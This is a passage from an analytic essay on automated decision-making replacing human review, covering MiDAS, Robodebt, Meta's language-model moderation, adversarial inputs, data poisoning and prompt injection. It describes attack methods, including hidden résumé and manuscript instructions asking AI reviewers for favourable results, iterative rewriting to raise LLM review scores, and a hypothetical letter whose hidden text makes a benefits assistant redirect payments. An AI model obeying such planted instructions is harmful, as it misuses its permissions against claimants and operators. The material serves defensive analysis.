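If the final computer-only total includes the whole first batch, the state reversed about 75% of the cases it reviewed later. Some accounts, including Kohl's, apply the 93% rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but that rate is too high for the full set. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) reports that the state overturned 43,928 of the 62,784 findings in the final review, or 70%.

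A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS often detected a real discrepancy but misidentified the reason for it. A caseworker might have learned the reason by asking, and that reason determined whether someone had to repay $10,000 or $50,000.

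The error rate was 85% for the computer's own decisions and roughly half that, 44%, when an investigator was involved. This comparison may understate how many errors investigators caught, because the state reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, which excludes any accusations investigators had already dismissed. If 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were false accusations, the same share as among the computer's own decisions, and investigators never dismissed a true one, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 to bring the false share of the remaining findings down to 44%. Their chance of missing an error, *m*, would then be only about 0.14. However, the agency did not send cases to investigators at random, and the accusations they received may have been stronger to begin with.

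Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for a human check on accusations of fraud, and the interim figures help explain it. In 72% of the reversals among staff-handled cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who accepted the averaged figure would reach the same wrong answer as the software, however carefully they read the file. Some of these reversals reflected missing evidence, because the state dropped the accusation if the employer did not supply weekly figures.

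Michigan also provides a rare test of whether appeals show how accurate a system is. The agency settled 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of all those covered by the two totals. This low appeal rate was a poor guide to accuracy, since the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The results of the appeals were a better guide, as judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that the state auditor examined. But nobody could have known that the unappealed cases were similar until the state had reviewed them.

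### Twenty-two months to switch it off

Warning signs appeared well before the agency acted. FOX 17 (2016) reported on an audit that found the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. According to a 2021 ruling (*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, FindLaw), the head of the policy unit said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and nobody had listened. The agency's director received updates on the project every week or two, yet testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" with it. She had the automatic decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then, the system had been running for 22 months and the press had been critical for some time.

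The fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to figures that MIRS News Service attributes to the legislature's fiscal agency. This growth may have made the fault harder to recognise, because false accusations increased the total just as better fraud detection could have been expected to.

In September 2015 the Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make findings of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) states that trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case since August 2015. However, the claimants in the 2018 case alleged that these staff used no more discretion than the software had. The state finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017 and promised refunds of $20.8 million. In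 January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

The missing staff can't be blamed for the whole disaster, because the agency changed several other things at the same time. It replaced its computer system, reopened years of old claims, averaged wages and treated silence as an admission, while a severe penalty multiplied the cost of each mistake. With the same rules and more staff, it would still have accused many innocent people, though probably fewer. A caseworker who had to telephone each of them might have recognised the pattern within weeks.

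### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's welfare department made the same averaging error as Michigan, on a larger scale. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, examined how the department had tried to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a full year. Before the scheme, an officer who noticed a mismatch would investigate and could ask the employer for payslips.

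From 2015 the department removed most of that work, and from mid-2016 an online system took over much of what was left. The department wrote to the person asking them to explain the mismatch. If they did not respond or could not produce old payslips, the system spread the total evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

A person might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then spend six months on benefits with no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the system would treat all 13 reports as false. Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income never changes, but people who claim benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have a constant income.

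The department had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 a week. The errors were worse because the department also shifted the burden of proof onto the people it accused, and because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

The delay came despite repeated warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law. Complaints and press reports multiplied at the end of 2016, and from early 2017 members of an appeals tribunal began to set debts aside. The department did not challenge those decisions in court, so each one applied to a single person and the rule stayed in place. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful. In May 2020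 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

Robodebt shows how much damage an automated system can do with a bad input after an organisation removes the step that used to correct it. The officer with the payslips had information that the system lacked, whereas Michigan's investigators, in many cases, had only the averaged wages. Robodebt was an arithmetic rule that any official could have checked by hand, so it cannot show how often a learned model would be wrong. But a learned model given averaged incomes would have had the same problem with its input, and its error would have been harder to find by hand.

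### Meta's language models

Meta's case is still developing and is closer to what many companies now plan. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems to moderate Facebook and Instagram once they consistently outperformed its existing methods (Meta, 2026). By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported these figures, which Wallace (2026) cites in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

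Meta says that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It reported that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught twice as much violating content as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. People who post in languages that no reviewer could read might well be better off. But Meta has not published the number of mistakes behind the 13% figure, so the error rate could still be high despite the improvement.

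The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that while the reviewers were leaving, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for some of this work, to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one model does not establish the accuracy of its replacement. The models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so they will have fewer new decisions to learn from as Meta replaces those reviewers. The Financial Times expected replacing reviewers to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost was the reason.

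Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their complaints that the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Some teams had shrunk by half. One employee tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that those teams no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could fix a complicated case. These employees have inside knowledge, but seeing colleagues lose their jobs may have affected their accounts, and they gave no error rates.

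### The wrongful bans and the election cases

The best-known mistakes are weaker evidence against the new models than they seem. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

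Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts that the Times asked about. If so, these cases say little about the accuracy of the new models. They are better evidence about correction. Meta had promised in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, yet Hanson's appeal was automated and Rodney needed a newspaper. (Hackers also took over Instagram accounts that spring by manipulating Meta's support chatbot, which is a different kind of failure.)

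During Brazil's autumn election, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted some of his posts and that its automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about his opponent. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone, and the opponent's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Prosecutors were not satisfied with Meta's explanation, arguing that the errors had differed between the candidates. Lula won the runoff on October 25.

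In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on October 17, at the height of a national day of action. The organisers could not get back in for several hours. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high activity. The next day he said security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading posts in intense bursts. He said they had wrongly taken the account down. Meta also blamed its systems for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate's page.

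The No Kings suspension came from a security system and the Brazilian mistranslation from a translation system, so neither was clearly caused by a language model that had replaced a reviewer. The two cases are similar in their timing. Protests and elections produce sudden bursts of activity that automated protections often treat as an attack, and for a few hours the people affected cannot wait for an appeal. Meta seems to have recognised this in Brazil, where the measures it offered the court included human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account.

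*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold. However, the count has the same weakness as YouTube's appeals, because the group counts only the takedowns it learns about and may learn about more of them as it becomes better known.

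### A better average with worse clusters

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be correct. Suppose a platform has to judge 1,000 posts containing a new protest slogan. Its reviewers make the wrong decision 5% of the time, and a model does so 13% less often, or 4.35% of the time. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, they will misjudge about 50 posts, and rarely fewer than 36 or more than 64. A single model may make the same mistake on every post, so in the extreme case it classifies all 1,000 correctly or all 1,000 incorrectly. It could misclassify one slogan in 23 and still have a lower average error rate than the reviewers, but supporters of the cause behind that slogan would have all their posts removed at about the same time.

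Most real cases lie between these extremes. If a batch contains *n* decisions, each with a chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of errors (a measure of how much it varies from batch to batch) is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

For the independent reviewers, *ρ* is 0 and the result is about 7. For the model, the result rises to about 21 if *ρ* is 0.01 and to 204 if *ρ* is 1. Human reviewers' correlation is not zero either, because they share a rulebook and some prejudices, but thousands of them are unlikely to misread the same slogan in the same way within the same hour.

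Appeals can also reverse the comparison. In a hypothetical million decisions, reviewers might make 50,000 mistakes and the model 43,500. If people can appeal to a human and the platform fixes 60% of the reviewers' mistakes, 20,000 remain. If automated appeals fix only 40% of the model's mistakes, 26,100 remain, so the more accurate system leaves more people wrongly punished. In this example, automated appeals would have to fix more than 54% of the model's mistakes to leave fewer people wrongly punished. The 13% figure compares initial decisions, while the employees and banned users are mostly describing what happened afterwards. A simple average also gives a deleted holiday photograph the same weight as a deleted business.

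Meta could resolve much of the dispute by publishing data it probably already has. Outsiders would need the number of mistakes as well as the percentage change, broken down by language, country, type of violation and type of penalty. They would also need the results for election weeks and other crises, the size of the largest clusters of identical errors, the share of mistakes that Meta corrected, and how long each correction took. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, made a similar request in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* soon after the March announcement. They welcomed the possible benefits but asked Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones, audit the systems' actual performance regularly and accept independent oversight.

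The fairest test would compare people and models on the same cases. Meta could send a random sample of posts and accounts to both, without showing either the other's decisions, and have independent experts judge the cases where the decisions differed and some where they matched. Meta would have to start the test while it still employs enough experienced reviewers for it.

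## Manipulating what the model sees and learns from

Nobody intended the mistakes in Michigan and Australia, or most of those at YouTube. But when a model determines who gets paid, hired or published, the people affected have a reason to influence its output. Some alter a single input, some rearrange their affairs to suit a known rule, and some corrupt the data used to train the next version of the model. A human checker can stop some of these attempts, often by making them slow and risky, but others would fool both the checker and the model.

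### Small changes that reverse an answer

An adversarial input is one that somebody has made or altered on purpose so that a model gives the answer they want. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning systems, sets out the usual form of the problem. The attacker starts with an input *x* and looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *o*

where *f* is the model and *o* is the answer the attacker wants. The change must also stay within a budget, written ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, which limits how far the new input can differ from the old one. For a photograph, researchers usually set the budget so low that a person would not notice the difference. Such changes exist because a model only approximates the true boundary between, say, honest and fraudulent claims, and the attacker looks for places where the two boundaries diverge.

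The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a linear score. Suppose the invented agency uses three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: how new the bank account is, how crowded the address is, and how closely the claimant's explanation resembles those in past frauds. The score is

0.5 × account + 0.3 × address + 0.2 × explanation

A fraudulent claim with feature values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.81, above the threshold of 0.7, so the agency stops the payment. If the fraudster can change each feature by up to 0.12, lowering all three by the full amount works best, because all three weights are positive. The values become 0.78, 0.68 and 0.48, the score falls to 0.69, and the agency pays.

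An attacker can move a linear score by at most *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that sum is 1, so a budget of 0.12 can move the score by 0.12. If the score used 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, the sum would be 10, and a change of 0.012 in each feature could have the same effect. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can together change the model's answer.

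Most modern models are not linear, but an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient and use it in place of the weights. The gradient measures how much a slight change in each part of the input would change the score. An attacker without a copy can submit variations of an input and see how the output changes. This takes longer, especially if the system limits the number of attempts and does not reveal exact scores.

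### The value of ending retries

The agency's model misses 10% of fraudulent claims. If a fraud ring kept submitting different claims, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, it would have a 52% chance of at least one success after 7 attempts and 90% after 22. Real attempts are not independent, so the ring's chances would be lower if it barely changed its claims and higher if it learned from each refusal.

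With the careful reviewers from the earlier example, who wrongly clear 5% of the true flags, the ring's first claim succeeds 14.5% of the time: 10% because the model misses it and 4.5% because a reviewer clears it. If a reviewer who catches the claim also identifies the people behind it and bars them, the ring's chance of success stays at 14.5% however many times it is willing to try. Software could also bar everyone it flags, but most of the agency's flags are false, so an automatic ban would shut out 19,800 honest claimants a year.

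### Images, attachments and a false news post

Medical images were an early worry. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built models to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and fooled all three, with and without access to the model's internal workings. Some of their changes were visible patches, which a doctor would probably have questioned. Others were invisible to people, so a doctor would not have noticed the tampering but could still have made the right diagnosis.

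That protection is weakest for borderline images. Specialists often disagree about these, so an expert might see nothing odd in the model's wrong answer. The doctor would also have to look at the image before seeing the model's answer, because radiologists in the mammogram experiment often accepted wrong suggestions.

Gmail scans attachments for malware. Because thorough scanning is slow, a model called Magika first identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika rather than the scanners. They made Magika misidentify files in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of each file, so that a harmful document could go to the wrong scanner. With Gmail's permission, they showed that some of their files got past the whole system.

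A human checker would have added little here, because nobody could inspect every attachment, and a person who opened one of these files might have seen an ordinary document. Google had published Magika with the same internal parameters that Gmail used, so outsiders could study an exact copy. Nasr and colleagues helped Google deploy a version that was harder to attack. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time.

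An input can also mislead a model without any such engineering. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered soon after the news agency disowned the post. Many observers blamed trading programs that react to news automatically, though their effect is hard to separate from that of human traders. A person might well have believed the report too, since it came from a trusted source, but a cautious trader could have waited a minute to see whether any other news organisation confirmed it.

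### Changing the facts to suit the rule

People can also respond to a model by changing their behaviour or paperwork. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose its pupils, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

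"Strategic Classification" describes the manipulation of a classifier as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant knows the rule and can change their own features at a cost, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it has to choose a rule that accounts for the changes people will make.

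Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs £2, and parents would pay anything under £100 for a place. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with between 51 and 99 will buy the rest. If it asks for 149, it will admit exactly the families it wanted, because a family with 100 books will spend £98 on another 49, but a family with 99 would have to spend £100.

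Hardt and colleagues show that this kind of adjustment can work nearly as well as possible when the cost of a change has a simple structure, as it does with books. In general, even a roughly optimal rule can be computationally intractable to find. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard model even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of its cost was imprecise.

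But the school's defence harms the families it wanted to admit. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this harm the social burden, the average cost that qualified people must bear to be classified correctly. The burden is also uneven. A family with 120 books needs another 29, and if it cannot spare £58, its child loses the place. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyses this inequality and compares it to test preparation, which richer families can more easily afford.

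A teacher could interview the child and ask about one of the books. This would make gaming the system harder for families who don't read, without burdening those who do. A higher threshold cannot do that. But wealthy parents can also pay for interview coaching, and a teacher may mistake polish for ability.

Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the results. A government agency may also have a legal duty to explain how it makes decisions.

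American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and for decades some providers have chosen the codes that pay the most, a practice called upcoding. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that upcoding was arguably already an attack on the algorithms that set payments. They warned that someone could choose codes that were each truthful but together produced an unusually high payment. A clerk who checked each code against the patient's record would find nothing false. The clerk might notice a pattern across all of one doctor's claims, since some doctors billed the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time, but a program can count such claims at least as well.

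In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) warned readers of *Science* about such attacks. Slee (2019) replied in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that these attacks look surprisingly like the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the proposed defences might do more harm than good. For example, a doctor might reword a note because the software would otherwise refuse a treatment that the patient needs. The software would receive the same kind of altered input from a fraudster, but a human reviewer could phone and ask why the note was worded that way.

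### Hidden text in job applications

Applicants sometimes put text in a résumé that software can extract but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%.

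More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden skills, job titles or experience, apparently to improve the applicant's match with the job, rather than instructions to a language model. In the longer-running of two sets of résumés, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Hidden keywords were therefore in use well before most employers had language models, and they can mislead a simple keyword search too.

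Zhang and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low, although they call it a lower bound. They estimated from a manual check that 86% of the detector's flags were correct, which would leave about 1,750 real cases. They also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, as many as 3% of the résumés that passed could still contain it. The figures also count every attempt, whether or not the applicant got the job.

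A recruiter reading the printed résumé would not see the hidden text. Software can also exclude it by checking whether the extracted text is visible on the page. Zhang and colleagues' main detector looks for text that is tiny or blends into the background, then asks a language model whether it is there to deceive. This costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. In a test, two general-purpose detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the hidden text, because a hidden list of skills reads like a visible one. None of these detectors would catch an applicant who lied in visible text, and a recruiter might not discover the lie until the interview.

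Hidden instructions need a different defence. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested artificial résumés that used nine methods of concealment, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result. Filtering out suspicious text still let 16.7% of attacks succeed, while keeping the résumé's text separate from the model's instructions stopped them all. However, the attacks were synthetic, and separation alone would probably not stop the hidden keywords that most real offenders use, because those keywords list skills rather than give the model instructions.

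### Papers written for an automated reviewer

Some researchers now use language models when they review papers for academic journals and conferences. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv in July 2025 with hidden instructions aimed at these models, most of them asking for a positive review. Lin thinks the true number is higher, since authors could add an instruction for the review and delete it before making the paper public. Some people defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, but Lin rejects this defence because catching them doesn't require asking for a positive review.

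It is less clear whether the instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user had asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real instructions and could not show that it helped, because the model praised the paper even without the instruction and still mentioned weaknesses when it was included.

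Authors can also influence an automated reviewer without using hidden prompts. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, used an AI system to rewrite the abstracts, discussions and other framing of unpublished papers without changing the methods, data or results. After each rewrite, the system got new reviews from a language model and used the comments to plan the next rewrite, for up to eight rounds. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

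In one case, the reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The rewritten version described the same two datasets as complementary. The reviewer then listed this as a strength, and the paper's score rose from 3 to 6.

Repeated attempts seem to have raised scores much more than a single one. On a smaller group of papers reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4, a single rewrite raised scores by 0.33 points and the full method raised them by 1.53. The two methods also differed in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes another study in which rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points.

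Human reviewers also respond to good presentation, and Yang and colleagues did not test how much these rewrites would have impressed them. But an author can privately try eight drafts on a language model, and can't do that with the people who will judge the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also reports that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, so wording that raises one automated reviewer's score may raise the others' too. When a paper lacked an important experiment, its score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5 despite the rewriting. Newer models may also be less affected by rewriting than the three in the experiment.

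A human reviewer helps only if they read the paper, rather than pasting it into a language model and submitting the answer. The AI conference AAAI has tried a more careful approach, adding an AI review without a score to each paper's usual human reviews.

### Corrupting the training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it behaves as the attacker wants. An untargeted attack makes the model less accurate overall, while a targeted one changes its answers for particular cases. If an organisation collects its training data from the public, attackers can submit corrupted data without breaking into a database.

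*Security and Privacy* gives the example of a platform that learns from users' reports. Someone who wants a harmless picture removed could upload similar pictures and report them as violent from another account. Suppose the model's score for a picture is the share of similar training pictures labeled "violent", and the platform removes any picture scoring 0.7 or more. If 20 of 100 similar pictures have that label, the attacker needs to add 167 false examples to reach the threshold. If only 2 of 10 have it, 17 are enough. Real models learn in more complicated ways, but unusual cases are often easier to poison because there is less genuine data to outweigh the false examples.

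The documented cases are mostly crude. In 2015, an antivirus company that collected malware samples through a website accused a competitor of uploading harmless files as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations, and within 24 hours users had taught it to make antisemitic statements. Groups also flood films and games with bad reviews for political reasons, which can distort recommendations.

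A person who looked at the reported pictures before they entered the training data would see that they were harmless, and anyone who read Tay's new material could have kept it out. Outsiders could not easily control the labels that the agency's caseworkers assigned. If an agency instead treats every unchallenged payment as honest, it lets undetected fraudsters label their own claims as honest.

Human review is a poor defence against false examples when there is too much data to read or the examples look plausible. An attacker might also get a job labelling data. Having several people label each item makes it harder for one of them to corrupt the labels, but few organisations could afford that for millions of items.

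### Do real attackers use these methods?

Researchers have published many sophisticated attacks, but there is little evidence that criminals use them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a security company's model for detecting phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small group of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that have been known for decades.

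In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts. The third-placed team needed 608 but finished before any other team. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, a few hundred extra attempts may matter less than the time it takes to plan a clever attack.

Later work mostly supports this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no firm evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection systems, and notes that outsiders can't normally query these systems. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks made without access to the model worked less well on commercial cloud services than earlier papers had suggested.

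This evidence is incomplete, however, because the 9,000 samples were only those about which the model was uncertain. If an attack had made the model confident that a fake page was genuine, the page would not have gone to the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The study also depended on people examining doubtful cases, so a company that had removed them would know even less about how attackers were fooling its model.

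The Gmail test is the best counterexample, because the gradient method seemed easier than writing malware that could hide from a specialised scanner. But the attackers were researchers, so the test shows that such an attack is practical, not that criminals have used one. Simple tricks are the more urgent problem for an organisation without human checkers, since the fraud ring could defeat the agency's model just by guessing.

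### Can system design replace a robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one that attackers cannot easily fool. Training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and it is usually less accurate on ordinary cases. They think changing the system around the model is often better.

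Their argument rests on a comparison of costs. Write *A* for the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* for the share of its cases that are attacks, and *r* for the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is no worse on attacks than on other cases. Leaving out the cost of training, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting for a robust model is

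*r* × *p* × *A* / (1 − *p* + *r* × *p*)

In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of cases are attacks, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The robust model is then worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points.

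Removing the human checker can increase both *p* and *r*. Attacks become more common if a failed attempt has no consequences, and more damaging if the same trick keeps working until somebody notices. An organisation that estimated *p* and *r* while it had reviewers can't assume that its estimates will hold without them.

Raff and colleagues consider evasion (fooling a finished model) a realistic threat when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company, but they left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay. Excluding those cases makes sense if the question is whether to pay for a robust model, but it understates how easily outsiders can corrupt a system that learns from them. They also consider attacks with full knowledge of a model generally impractical, unless there has been a data breach or customers have received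 a copy. Anyone could get a copy of Magika because Google had published it.

They recommend several changes to the surrounding system, and some of these depend on people more than others.

| Measure | What happens if no people are involved |
|---|---|
| Require a payment card or proof of identity | Still works unless attackers can fake it |
| Retrain the model so that old attacks stop working | Still works if new labels are reliable |
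| Add a digital signature to each training label | Reveals later tampering, but not labels that were false from the start |
| Investigate unusual users | Becomes an automatic penalty, which also hits honest users |
| Check a random sample of predictions | Fails, because someone has to establish the right answers |
| Review new data and models before release | Fails, unless another reliable check replaces the reviewer |

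Some protections work without a person reviewing every case. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block most large-scale attacks before they reach the more advanced models. The detector also delays its response, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from each attempt. The agency could limit how many claims name the same bank account, although it would have to make exceptions for places like the hostel.

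Identity checks are less dependable when a model does them. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters fooled it with stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) and obtained $77 million. The best remedy Raff and colleagues suggest is in-person registration followed by a digital key. This would restore a human check, but only once per user rather than for each invoice.

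Their argument is therefore strongest for an organisation that stops checking every case but keeps people to investigate suspicious users, label data and approve new models, and much weaker for one that removes those people too. Raff and colleagues also make an exception for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other firms' products, and advise them to assess their models and strengthen the riskiest ones. This exception includes benefits agencies.

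Even the random checks they recommend for everyone would give the agency only a rough limit on *p*. If its staff examined 1,000 of the 971,200 unflagged claims and found no attacks, the rest could still contain as many as 2,900. A ring with 200 successful claims would have only a 19% chance of appearing in the sample.

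## Exploiting a model that has permission to act

A fraud ring that fools the invented agency's fraud model still has to submit a false claim for every payment it steals. Suppose the agency adds a chat assistant, built on a language model, that can look up any claim and change the bank account that receives the money. Someone who gets the assistant to change an honest claimant's account will collect that person's benefit without submitting a false claim for the fraud model to score. The theft would work even if the fraud scores were perfectly accurate, because it exploits the assistant's permissions rather than a prediction error.

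### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers let Tymshare's compiler write to files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

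The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the compiler gained an extra permission. Finding the mistake would have required checking every case in which the compiler wrote a file.

A language model with tools has the same weakness. The surrounding program combines the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents into one text for the model, then carries out the model's commands with the assistant's permissions. A command that names a bank account doesn't show whether the account came from the agency's records or from a stranger's message.

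### What prompt injection adds

Tymshare's user had to run the compiler, but prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an assistant without ever contacting it, by placing instructions in something it will read. Suppose a claimant sends the agency a letter with an instruction in faint text at the bottom for any AI system to change the bank account on another claim, and a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the letter. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it uses the caseworker's authority to make the change. This could redirect a payment, whereas hidden instructions in a résumé could at most win an interview.

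David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

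Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. These measures make attacks harder, but David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever rule them out completely. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the harm it can do when an attack succeeds.

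### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted account recovery tool. Meta had good reason to automate this work. Recovering a locked account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that AI had helped raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the United States and Canada, but did not give the rate itself. In March 2026, Meta launched a support assistant that could reset passwords and typically replied in under five seconds.

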